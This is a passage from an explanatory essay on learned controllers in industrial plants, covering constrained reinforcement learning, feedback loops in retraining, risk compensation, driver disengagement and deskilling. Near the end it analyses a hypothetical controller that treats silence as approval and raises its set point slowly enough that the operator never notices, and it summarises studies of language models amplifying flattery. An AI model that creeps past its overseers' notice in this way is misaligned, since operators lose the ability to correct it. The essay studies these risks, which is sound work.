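Methods that learn a price for violations tend to overshoot. The simplest case shows why. Let s be the set point, s* the set point at which the cost equals the budget, and v the value of a degree. If reward and cost both rise in a straight line with s, training follows

ds/dt = a · (v − λ)

dλ/dt = η · (s − s*)

where a and η are learning speeds. When s passes s*, the price λ starts to rise, but the set point keeps rising too until λ exceeds v. By then it is well over the limit, and it has to fall below s* before the price comes down again. The two go on oscillating, with the set point above s* for half of every cycle. Its average is exactly s*, so the average looks perfect throughout.

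*Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares this update to the integral term of a PID controller, since both accumulate past error. In 2020 Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel added the proportional and derivative terms to reduce the overshoot. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats the whole training process as a feedback loop with unknown disturbances, but its tests were all in simulation.

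*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) compared 12 training methods on nine simulated robot tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, with five training runs per method on each task. Some tasks penalised excessive speed and others penalised entering unsafe regions. The cost budget was 25. The table gives the results for six of the methods at the end of training.

| Method | How it treats the limit | Tasks over budget | Highest cost on any task |
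|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | Learned price | 4 of 9 | 30.5 |
| CPPO-PID | Learned price with PID terms | 4 of 9 | 32.7 |
| IPO | Penalty that rises steeply near the limit | 8 of 9 | 34.7 |
| C-TRPO | Small updates restricted to policies estimated to be safe | 3 of 9 | 34.8 |
| EPO | Penalty adjusted by a separate network | 1 of 9 | 25.2 |
| CSPO | Learned price plus a correction for how steeply the cost changes | 0 of 9 | 24.5 |

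Some of the excesses are smaller than the statistical uncertainty. However, the costs are interquartile means, which leave out the highest quarter of the values, so they are a poor guide to the worst episodes. CSPO, the researchers' own method, also went over budget during training. On a task with a simulated humanoid, CSPO took about two rounds of training to get back within budget where the cost responded weakly to changes in the controller, and about six where it responded strongly.

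Judging by these results, optimisation moves a controller to its limit only when there is something to gain there. On five of the nine tasks, CSPO finished at between 23.4 and 24.5, more than 93% of its budget. On two others it finished at 7.1 and 4.8 and still earned more reward than the other five methods in the table.

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found similar instability on three benchmark suites, again with a budget of 25. They attribute this to methods that penalise a controller only after it has crossed the limit, so they add a small reward for staying inside it. When they reduced the setting that controls the size of this reward from 0.5 to 0.1, the controllers performed better on the task but frequently broke the limit. *SGPC* (2026) describes oscillations around the limit as common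 in methods that learn how heavily to weight the penalty.

All these researchers were promoting new methods and had reason to emphasise the faults of older ones. Still, their results agree with each other and with the simple equations above. Their evidence comes from simulated robots during training, and a controller that engineers freeze before installing it will not oscillate in this way. The finding matters most for plants that might let a controller keep training in service.

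### What real installations have reported

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the best-known early result. At first, the system recommended settings to staff. In 2018 Google and DeepMind announced that it now controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes it chose the settings that its neural networks predicted would use the least energy within a set of safety limits, and the local control system checked them before applying them. The companies had deliberately confined the system to a narrow operating range, and operators could take over. Savings rose from about 12% to about 30% over nine months as the system gathered more data, so its behaviour changed in service.

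Google and DeepMind later worked with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems, to control the cooling of two commercial sites. Live experiments reduced energy use by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. The researchers listed learning from existing records and satisfying constraints among their main difficulties.

The published results from these sites, and from the ENEOS and Aramco plants, describe savings and reliability, but they don't show how close the equipment ran to its limits. A controller can save energy by letting a room get warmer, which reduces the margin, or by running each chiller at its most efficient load, which may not. To show which happened, an operator would have to publish how far the plant was from each limit before and after the controller was installed. There is no clear public example of this for a learned controller.

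Research on controllers that keep learning during operation has a similar gap. Zhuo and colleagues trained a controller on a simulated reactor of 7.08 cubic metres, then let it continue learning on one of 6.90 cubic metres to imitate a small modelling error. It did better than a controller that learned from scratch, and they conclude that engineers can safely fine-tune it online. But their score measures how far the coolant valve is open and how far the concentration is from its target. The score has no term for a temperature limit, so the result supports a claim about economic performance but not about safety.

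### Can running closer to the limit be safer?

A steady controller near the limit can be safer than an unsteady crew further away. Suppose the reactor's limit is 100 °C and its temperature readings are normally distributed. A crew that runs it at 90 °C with a standard deviation of 4 °C is 2.5 standard deviations from the limit, and about 0.6% of readings exceed it. A controller that runs it at 95 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C has half the margin in degrees but is five standard deviations from the limit, so its readings exceed the limit about 20,000 times less often. The controller also makes more product. This supports Rasmussen's view that working near a known boundary can be safer than demanding a wide margin.

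Some evidence suggests that learned controllers can be steadier. In Zhuo and colleagues' simulated reactor, the variance of the score was 0.72 with their learned controller, 1.37 with a rival method and 4.82 with a fixed set point from real-time optimisation. The score measures economic performance, though, and the temperature may have varied differently. Hard limits strengthen the case, because a filter or interlock acts every time unless it fails or somebody disables it, whereas a crew can ignore a procedure.

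At 95 °C, the controller is safer than the crew only while its standard deviation stays below 2 °C. If the deviation rose to 4 °C, about 11% of its readings would exceed the limit. The safety advantage also depends on not using all of the reduction in variation to run closer to the limit. A controller that applies the back-off formula raises its set point every time the variation falls, so the rate of exceedance stays at 1 in 1,000 and the whole benefit goes to production. Capping the set point at 95 °C would keep part of the benefit as safety.

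A margin also gives people time to respond when something breaks, and reducing variation does not give them more. If a coolant pump fails and the reactor heats by 1 °C a minute toward a limit of 100 °C, the crew has ten minutes from 90 °C but only five from 95 °C, however steady the temperature was before. Engineers therefore need to calculate the back-off for such faults separately from the back-off for normal variation, and use the larger of the two.

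## What happens when a model is retrained on data that its own actions have shaped?

The controller that recalculated its back-off during a calm season had accurate data, but the conditions did not last. Retraining can also go wrong because a controller's own decisions help to produce the data. Suppose engineers replace the reactor's set-point controller every year with a version fitted to the previous year's log. Each version predicts how the reactor will respond to each possible feed rate, then chooses a rate. The plant's computer records the resulting temperature, and the next version learns from that record. The log therefore covers only the conditions that the old version's choices produced.

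### Direct and hidden loops

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and other Google engineers, describes two kinds of feedback loop. In a direct feedback loop, a model influences which data it will later learn from. In a hidden feedback loop, a deployed model changes the data that later train it or another model, but less obviously, through another system or through people. For example, one program may choose the products on a web page and another the reviews. Changing the first alters what visitors click on, and so alters the training data of the second. Two investment firms' share-price models can affect each other in the same way, because both firms trade in the same market.

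Two controllers could shape each other's training data if their reactors share a supply of cooling water. If the first controller starts to draw more water on hot afternoons, the second reactor's log will show poor cooling at those hours. Once retrained on that log, the second controller may draw water earlier, which changes the first reactor's data. Engineers who checked either controller alone might find nothing wrong with it.

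Other feedback loops involve people. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, mention workers who are supposed to label training data by hand but give the job to an AI model. Something similar could happen in a control room if operators usually accept the controller's recommendations and engineers later train a new version on the operators' decisions. The new version would then learn mostly from the old one.

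Sculley and colleagues warn that feedback loops are harder to detect when they act gradually, which may happen when engineers update a model only once a year.

### What a decision can change

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sort feedback loops into five types according to which part of the decision process the decision affects. They then checked the types against 24 papers, many of them about the fairness of automated decisions about people. The reactor examples in the table are invented.

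| Loop | What the decision alters | Example from Pagan and colleagues | Reactor example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who or what comes up for a decision | People with foreign accents stop using a speech recogniser that misunderstands them | Planners stop sending a difficult feedstock to the reactor |
| Individual | The real characteristics of the person or thing | News recommendations shift a reader's opinions | Hotter running ages the catalyst |
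| Feature | The measurements, but not the thing measured | A repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score | Cooling near the thermometer lowers the reading but not the hottest spot |
| Outcome | The result, before anyone records it | A high interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default | An early shutdown prevents the overheating that a model predicted |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | A lender learns about repayment only from people who got loans | Temperatures that the controller avoids never appear in the log |

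Pagan and colleagues also simulated a platform that recommends a video to 1,000 users. In one run, users who did not get the recommendation left, and newcomers joined each of two groups in proportion to its current size. The group with less interest in the video shrank from 504 users to 89 over 10,000 steps, then stayed near that size. In another run, the platform initially underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each recommendation gave the platform a new measurement of a user's interest, and after 50,000 steps the error had almost disappeared, so a feedback loop can correct a model's errors as well as reinforce them.

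### When retraining settles

A bank that considers a customer risky may charge a high interest rate, which makes the customer more likely to default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when acting on it changes the outcome in this way. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears while a model with parameters θ is in service. Retraining then follows the rule

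next θ = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(current θ)

where the loss measures how bad a prediction is. If the rule returns the same θ, the model is performatively stable, and more retraining will not change it.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the data depend weakly enough on the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives the condition as

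ε < γ / β

Here ε limits how far the data can move when θ changes by one unit, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. When the loss curves strongly, a small shift in the data moves the best θ only a little. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining can diverge if the loss is not curved enough or not smooth, or if ε exceeds γ/β.

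In a hypothetical plant, a model forecasts how much cooling water the reactor will need, in cubic metres an hour, and the plant reserves that amount. The basic load needs 10, but when the plant reserves more water, the set-point controller raises the feed rate, which creates extra demand. The average need is therefore 10 + εθ, where θ is the forecast and ε is the demand that each reserved cubic metre creates. Each retraining sets θ to the average need under the previous forecast. For squared error, γ equals β, so retraining converges if ε is below 1.

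With ε = 0.5, the forecast rises from 10 to 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and settles at 20. The table is for a cooling system that can supply at most 18.

| Version | Forecast | Average need in service | Forecast error | Spare cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 1.25 | −0.75 |
| Final | 20 | 20 | 0 | −2 |

The forecast error halves with every version, so an engineer who judged the model by its accuracy would see steady improvement. Meanwhile the spare cooling runs out, and under version 3 the reactor needs more water than it can get. In practice the automatic shutdown would stop the reactor at that point, so the last row shows only what retraining would have led to. This is machine-driven drift, because each retraining raised the feed rate and nobody chose the increase.

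With ε = 1.1, the forecast grows without limit, from 10 to 21, 33.1 and 46.4. With ε = 1, it rises by 10 with each retraining and there is no stable model, as *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) shows for a nearly identical example. A negative ε means that a high forecast lowers demand. At −0.5 the forecast settles at about 6.7, but at −1.1 it swings from 10 to −1, 11.1 and −2.2, and the swings keep growing. So it makes sense to check whether a loop settles, as Pagan and colleagues recommend, and not only whether its feedback is positive or negative.

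### A stable model can be wrong or unsafe

The final cooling forecast is perfectly accurate, but meeting it would take more water than the plant has. Retraining would have settled at 20 whether the supply was 18 or 180, because the loss measures only forecast error.

A stable model may not be the most accurate one available. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose a forecast of 50% + θ makes the chance of heads 70% + 0.2θ. Retraining settles on a forecast of 75%, which matches the actual chance of heads. But a forecast of about 83% has a lower average squared error, 0.183 against 0.188. This forecast is too high, since the coin then comes up heads only 77% of the time, but its average error is lower because a more one-sided coin is easier to predict.

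*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model, meaning the only one that retraining leaves unchanged, can be the worst possible one. In a simple example, the loss is θ²/2 − zθ and the data value z is 0.75θ. Retraining treats z as fixed and sets θ equal to it, so θ shrinks by a quarter each time and approaches zero. But with the model's effect on z included, the loss is −θ²/4, which is highest at zero. Retraining converges there because it doesn't account for the benefit of a larger θ. The paper also cites a more reassuring result: if the loss changes only gradually with the data, the distance between a stable model and the best one is at most proportional to ε, the strength of the model's effect on the data. A weak effect can therefore do only limited harm to accuracy in such cases.

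Sometimes a harmful prediction produces the evidence that supports it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a model that estimates a patient's chance of dying. If the estimate is high, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then enters the records as a correct prediction. Because those records contain no evidence against the estimate, training later versions on them would not change it.

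A feedback loop can also make a model's predictions seem more certain than they are. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) analyses a mathematical model of a market in which sellers use prices from an algorithm trained on past sales. The algorithm's estimates of its own error become too low, and sellers rely on it too much. Sale prices can end up unrelated to what buyers would otherwise have paid. The researchers checked the components of their model against data from Zillow, an American property website. This is weaker evidence than observing the whole loop in a real market. If something similar happened to the reactor's estimate of σ, the back-off would be too small.

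### Three loops in plant control

The next three examples are hypothetical plant cases based on these mechanisms, with invented numbers. The documented parallels are in medicine, traffic and lending.

In the first case, maintenance prevents the failures that the model predicts. Suppose a strongly vibrating cooling pump has a 90% chance of failing within a year unless staff replace its bearings. They do so whenever a model predicts a chance of failure above 50%. The first version predicts 90%, so staff replace the bearings in every such pump and none fails. The next version, trained on that year's data, predicts that strongly vibrating pumps never fail. Staff leave the bearings alone, and 90% of the pumps fail. The third version predicts 90% again, and the cycle repeats. The guarantee of convergence does not apply, because a tiny rise in the prediction past 50% cuts the failure rate from 90%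 to zero.

Fybish and Susnjak describe the same effect in hospitals, where a warning that a patient is likely to be readmitted prompts extra care that prevents the readmission. For the pumps, engineers could restore the missing examples by inspecting each bearing that staff remove and recording a badly worn one as a failure that maintenance prevented.

Retraining can also make a demand forecast wrong. Suppose evening electricity demand would reach 100 megawatts on a cable that can carry 90, and an operator moves any forecast demand above 85 to the night. The first model forecasts 100, the operator moves 15, and the meter reads 85. A model retrained on that reading forecasts 85, so the operator moves nothing and the full demand overloads the cable. Adding the 15 megawatts back to the record before retraining would fix this. The correction is harder when customers decide for themselves how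 to respond to a price, because nobody knows how much they would have used otherwise. Traffic forecasts have a similar effect when drivers crowd onto the recommended route.

In the third example, a controller stops learning about a limit because it avoids operating near that limit. Suppose the reactor has run only between 88 and 92 °C for a year, which also leaves its controller without persistent excitation. If heat production doubles every 10 °C, a straight line fits the year's data almost perfectly but underestimates heat production at 100 °C by about 15%. Dirt in the cooling jacket could also lower the temperature at which the crew loses control, and the log would contain no direct evidence of this. Lenders have the same gap in their data because they do not find out whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

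A controller can drift toward a safety limit if engineers train each version only on recent data. For example, a controller may be rewarded for output and penalized for each reading above 100 °C. Once the last such reading is more than a year old, a training set that covers only the past year includes the extra output from higher temperatures but no penalties. The next version may choose a higher set point, and later versions may go higher still until the temperature exceeds the limit again. The airlines Dekker describes made a similar mistake when they treated each safe landing as evidence that they could lubricate parts less often. Engineers could keep every past reading above the limit in the training data, although old records describe the plant less accurately as it ages.

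Sculley and colleagues suggest adding some randomness to a model's choices, or keeping part of the data free of its influence. A website can easily add randomness by showing random products to a few visitors. A plant's engineers would need a simulator or a small test vessel, because they cannot safely heat a reactor to 101 °C as a test.

Uneven checking can also distort the data. In *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), a study of AI agents that check credit cases, analysts review every case the system flags but only 5% of those it clears. If a batch contained 20 false alarms and 20 missed cases, the analysts would find all the false alarms but, on average, only one missed case. A system that corrected only the errors they found would learn to raise fewer flags. The same could happen to the reactor's 95 °C alarm if engineers let a model adjust it, because crews investigate alarms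 far more often than periods without alarms. Counting each missed case in the 5% sample 20 times would correct the imbalance on average, but the estimate would rest on very few cases.

### What repeated retraining converges to

In work reviewed by Fybish and Susnjak, Khritankov argues that a model whose predictions feed into later predictions causes concept drift, and that the effects may appear only after some time in use. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) proves a limit on how fast this can happen. The proof traces the bias in each version to its training data, and the bias in that data to the previous version. If every version closely reproduces the frequencies in its training data, each round of retraining can add only a little bias.

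Those results leave open what happens when a model's influence is strong. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video. Watch time depends partly on the video's quality and partly on the prediction itself, because the platform promotes videos with high predictions. Hardt proves that retraining can still converge if engineers add a penalty δ on large predictions. In the cooling example, the rule becomes

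next θ = (10 + εθ) / (1 + δ)

and converges if ε is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. With ε = 1.1, a penalty of δ = 1 stops the forecast from running away, and it settles at 11.1. But the reactor then needs 22.2, twice the forecast. Hardt acknowledges that retraining recovers the ranking of alternatives and not their absolute values. A ranking is enough for a video platform, but a plant with a fixed supply of cooling water needs the absolute figure.

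Another of Hardt's results could be more useful to the plant, because it lets an engineer calculate the strength of the loop, ε, from three successive versions. The cooling forecasts rose by 5 and then by 2.5, so ε is 2.5/5 = 0.5. Without waiting for further versions, the engineer could calculate that the forecast would approach 20, above the supply of 18. This assumes that nothing else changed between versions, such as the feedstock or the condition of the catalyst. Hardt's proofs also assume unlimited data, and the results have not yet been tested on a plant.

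Language models can form a similar loop when developers train them on text from earlier models. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality and variety model collapse. It can happen because a limited sample may miss rare events. An event that makes up 1 in 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 1,000. If it is absent, a model that copies the sample's frequencies exactly will never produce it.

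Fresh data counteract this. If 10% of each new training set is real and the rest comes from the latest model, the error falls to a tenth of its initial value after 22 rounds, according to Hardt's formula. If developers instead keep all the old generated text and add new material in the same proportion, the error shrinks much more slowly, and each further tenfold reduction multiplies the total number of rounds needed by about ten billion.

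### Do traits grow when a model learns from itself?

Experiments on language models suggest that amplification is less common than the runaway examples might imply. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested for it in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, where "idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing more. They gave models a trait such as flattery, superstitious optimism or contempt for people, then fine-tuned (further trained) each new version on text from the version before. Another model scored the trait from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted it as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above that of the first trained version.

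Traits mostly stayed the same or faded. When the models learned from documents, traits grew in 12 of 270 trials. Growth was also rare when they learned from answers to questions, and it depended on small details. For example, superstitious optimism grew when the researchers started with 24 examples but faded almost completely with 26. When they repeated the 24-example run ten times with new random seeds, the trait grew in none of the repeats. Flattery grew again in five of ten repeats. Growth usually made the text worse, and one model ended up producing mostly lucky emojis.

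Preference training, which teaches a model to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely, gave a different result. Roe and colleagues took the preferred answers from the latest version and the rejected ones from the original model, and continued training from the latest version each cycle. Traits grew under a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme, while the text often stayed coherent. When the researchers restarted each cycle from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared. In the one exception, the growth stopped after the second cycle.

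Continued preference training moves each version of a model further from the original, so the changes can add up. A company that repeatedly updated a model on feedback from users who liked flattery could push it away from the original in the same way. Roe and colleagues used small data sets, 12 test questions per trait and only two model families, so larger commercial systems may behave differently.

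Restarting from the original model would not stop every loop. The cooling forecasts depend on earlier versions only through the plant's data, yet they still rise to 20 because each forecast changes how much water the reactor uses. In the experiments by Roe and colleagues, the models' text went directly into the next training set and changed nothing else. Their results are therefore encouraging for models trained on their own text, but provide little evidence about controllers that change the process they learn from.

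## How do operators adjust to automation that is itself adjusting?

Engineers retrain the controller on logs that also record what the operators did, and operators change their behaviour too. A crew that gets a steadier controller may watch it less closely, or may let the reactor run hotter because it seems safer. If the controller also learns from the crew's actions, each adjusts to the other. Much of the research on how people adjust comes from road safety.

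### How much of a safety gain do people use up?

Risk compensation means that people spend part of a safety gain on something else they want, such as speed or a chance to look away. For example, a driver whose car brakes better may follow the car in front more closely. A simple fraction expresses the size of the loss:

c = 1 − (actual fall in accidents / fall expected if nobody changed their behaviour)

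If engineers expect new brakes to prevent 20 accidents and the brakes prevent only 15, then c, the fraction of the expected gain that is lost, is 0.25. At c = 1 the brakes don't reduce accidents at all, and above 1 accidents increase.

Risk homeostasis is the stronger claim that c always returns to 1. Wilde (1982) argued in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk the population is willing to accept. If he is right, better brakes can reduce accidents only temporarily, and a lasting reduction requires persuading people to accept less risk.

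*Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, by Wilde, Robertson and Pless, sets out the arguments for and against the theory. One argument for it is that when countries switched from driving on the left to the right, drivers were more careful at first and accidents fell, but the improvement ended once drivers found the danger smaller than they had feared. This is good evidence that people adjust their caution to the danger they perceive. But the switch offered no lasting safety gain for drivers to offset by driving less carefully, so partial compensation would explain the result as well as full compensation.

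In *Risk homeostasis theory*, Hoyes found that people in a simulation overcompensated for a change in risk in specific driving behaviours, and counted this as support for the theory. The theory predicts a return to the old level of risk, so the result fits only if other behaviours offset the overcompensation. In *Risk homeostasis hypothesis*, O'Neill and Williams flatly reject Wilde's statement that road-safety research had validated his theory. Both worked at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. Most drivers also have accidents too rarely to notice a change in the rate, so it is hard to see how they could hold their risk constant.

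### Anti-lock brakes and the Munich taxis

Anti-lock brakes stop the wheels from locking under hard braking, so the driver can still steer. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes the best-known test of whether drivers offset this benefit by changing how they drive. Researchers in Munich randomly assigned taxi drivers to cabs with and without the brakes. Following Wilde, they predicted that the brakes would not reduce accidents in the long run. They collected data on accidents from 1981 to 1983, and on acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. They identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating their safety in certain conditions.

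Because assignment was random, cautious drivers could not have distorted the comparison by choosing the better brakes. However, the researchers measured behaviour at least two years after the period of the accident data, so they could not show that this behaviour had caused those accidents. Taxi drivers also have a financial reason to hurry and plenty of practice finding out what their brakes can do, so private motorists may compensate less.

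An experiment by NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, found no sign that drivers compensated for anti-lock brakes by driving less carefully. Each driver used one of six instrumented cars for two months, one month with anti-lock brakes and one without. The type of brake had no significant effect on any measure of how they drove, but a month may have been too short for new habits to form.

Crash statistics seem more favourable to Wilde. Another NHTSA report describes studies in which an increase in single-vehicle crashes almost completely cancelled the safety advantage of cars with anti-lock brakes on all four wheels. That makes c close to 1, but the increase could have causes other than drivers taking more risks. Britain's TRL, a transport research laboratory, found more accidents among older men and women in cars with anti-lock brakes. It suggested that something about the design kept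 many drivers from benefiting, perhaps because younger men were physically better able to use the brakes. A car that stops sooner on a wet road may also be hit from behind more often. So c measures the whole shortfall in safety, and risk compensation may account for only part of it.

Other devices seem to have kept more of their benefit. Early claims were that electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to prevent a skid, reduced crashes and injuries by up to 35%. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997) noted that little was known about which characteristics of a safety measure lead people to compensate. One plausible answer is that people adapt most to what they notice in ordinary use. A reactor crew sees a steadier temperature every day and may respond by running the reactor hotter, but the crew rarely sees the automatic shutdown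 operate.

Rasmussen agreed that people adapt but doubted that they regulate risk itself. He thought they respond to how well they can control the work as they approach the boundary. He also cited Taylor's observation that drivers speed up to stay alert when conditions demand too little of them. On this view, the wider margins he warned about are dangerous when they leave ordinary work feeling just as controllable but make recovery harder.

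Suppose engineers strengthen the reactor so that it is safe up to 105 °C, and the crew raises its usual temperature from 90 to 95 °C. The margin is still ten degrees, because the crew has used the whole improvement to increase output. But if heat production doubles every 10 °C, the reaction now produces about 41% more heat. If all cooling failed, the temperature would cross those ten degrees in about 30% less time, leaving the crew less time to respond.

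### Drivers after a month of partial automation

When automation makes a task safer, people can give up some of that safety to do something else. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, studied partial automation, which steers or controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. Twenty volunteers drove either a Range Rover Evoque or a Volvo S90, and the researchers recorded how often drivers took their hands off the wheel, used a phone or operated the car's electronics.

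IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that driver disengagement at first differed little or not at all between manual and automated driving. After a month with Volvo's Pilot Assist, which combines lane centring with cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement while using it as they had been at the start. Cruise control alone had a smaller effect.

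Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, followed this up with different versions of Pilot Assist. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* says the study had 29 volunteers and used data collected over three years. One group had the standard software, one had better lane centring, and one had better attention reminders. CarExpert reports that the first two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month, while the third stayed about the same. This suggests that changing the software can stop disengagement from growing, but the groups were small, and the third group's distraction was not necessarily low.

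In a companion study reported by Fast Company Middle East, 14 people with no experience of partial automation drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. They covered more than 12,000 miles and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. They responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel, which mostly kept the warnings from escalating. The researchers concluded that the drivers had learned the sequence of warnings. A nudge shows that a hand is on the wheel, but not that the driver is looking at the road.

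These trials measured attention, not crashes, so they cannot show whether the drivers were less safe overall. An automated car may react well enough to make up for some inattention. The results are still a reason to doubt any system that relies on people watching it as carefully in its second month as in its first.

### Do people lose the skill to work without automation?

A lost skill takes longer to regain than lost attention. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a loss among doctors who perform colonoscopies. Four Polish clinics had introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the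 three months after.

The share of these colonoscopies that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Adjusted for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The clinics also became busier between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those done with the software, rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have searched less thoroughly. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report withdrawal time, the time the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing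 the instrument out, which can strongly affect detection.

The results with the software switched on could also reflect a general decline in thoroughness. The detection rate on those examinations was 25.3%, below the original 28.4%, although the adjusted difference was not statistically significant. A loss of skill that the software only partly offset could produce the same pattern. The largest falls came at the two clinics with the highest initial rates, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that an unusually good period may have been followed by an ordinary one.

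*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a prospective trial in Norway with 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI software, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
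|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. After its removal, neither group's rate differed significantly from what it had been before the software was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the change in odds runs from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. A 24% fall in odds would take their rate from 28.3% to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one.

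*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) also found no decline over three years at a single centre, where half the rooms had the detection software. In 4,712 matched cases, doctors who already detected many adenomas improved even in the rooms without it, while those who detected fewer showed no significant change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, cautions that developers of the software were on the research team.

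A rapid loss of skill is possible, but these studies don't establish it well. The Norwegian and single-centre studies are stronger evidence than the Polish one because they were planned in advance and ran for longer. Their results may also depend on what information the software gives the doctor. A doctor can learn from a mark on the screen that immediately shows where a growth may be, but an operator has much less to learn from when a controller silently corrects a temperature.

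### When the controller learns from the operator

In the trials above, people adapted to devices that did not learn from them. Co-adaptation begins when the controller learns too. Suppose the reactor's set-point controller is rewarded for output and penalised whenever an operator overrides it. It could learn to raise the set point a little after each week without an override.

At first the operator checks every change. Nothing goes wrong, so she checks and overrides the controller less often. The controller treats weeks without overrides as approval and raises the set point by 0.1 °C a week. After a few months the screen usually shows 92 °C, and she judges new readings against that.

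A short calculation shows when she would notice. Suppose she steps in if the set point is more than 2 °C above what she considers normal, and each week her idea of normal moves a fraction f of the way to the current set point. If the controller raises the set point by r a week, the gap between the two approaches

gap = r / f

With r = 0.1 °C and f = 0.1, the gap never exceeds 1 °C, so the set point reaches 95 °C after 50 weeks without giving her a reason to step in. If the controller moved three times as fast, the gap would exceed 2 °C in week 11, at a set point of 93.3 °C. An operator who always compared the set point with the original 90 °C would catch even the slow rise in week 21. Small, gradual changes are usually a sensible precaution, but here they keep her from noticing the drift.

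The 95 °C alarm is a reference that does not shift with her habits. Ordinary variation in temperature would set it off well before the average reached 95 °C. That protection disappears if the crew gets used to silencing the alarm. A controller that learns from overrides would also count the silence as further approval.

### Why silence is poor evidence of approval

How much the controller can learn when the operator makes no correction depends on how closely the operator is watching. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new set point is too high. An attentive operator corrects a set point that is too high on 90% of shifts, and an inattentive one on 10%. Neither corrects a good one. After one shift without a correction, the chance that the set point is too high falls to about 9% if the operator is attentive, but only to about 47% if not.

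| Shifts without a correction | Chance that the set point is too high, attentive operator | Chance that the set point is too high, inattentive operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 47% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 42% |

A controller trained while the crew was attentive would treat three shifts without an intervention as near-certain proof that the set point was fine. Once the crew had stopped checking, a lack of interventions would be almost no evidence of that. Such shifts would also become more common, so the controller's confidence would rise as its evidence got worse. The Tesla warnings had a similar weakness, because an inattentive driver could produce the response that the car accepted.

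The driving trials directly support only the first step of this sequence, in which people watch less after a few quiet weeks. The second step depends on the controller's design, and engineers can prevent it. The third step, in which the operator's idea of what is normal shifts, resembles what Vaughan found among the engineers who accepted damaged shuttle seals.

### When two learners settle, oscillate or drift

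The operator and controller may also share the work of correcting disturbances. Suppose that a change in the feedstock calls for extra cooling. The operator supplies a share h of it by hand and the controller supplies a share a. The shortfall is

e = 1 − h − a

After each disturbance, both change their shares in proportion to the shortfall, the operator by p · e and the controller by q · e. The next shortfall is therefore

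new e = (1 − p − q) · e

The operator and controller settle if p + q is between 0 and 2. If the sum is above 1, cooling alternates between too little and too much, and above 2 these swings grow. The table shows what happens after an initial error of 10%.

| p (operator) | q (controller) | Error after five disturbances | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1% | Settles smoothly |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8% | Settles after swinging back and forth |
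| 1.2 | 0 | Almost zero | The operator settles alone |
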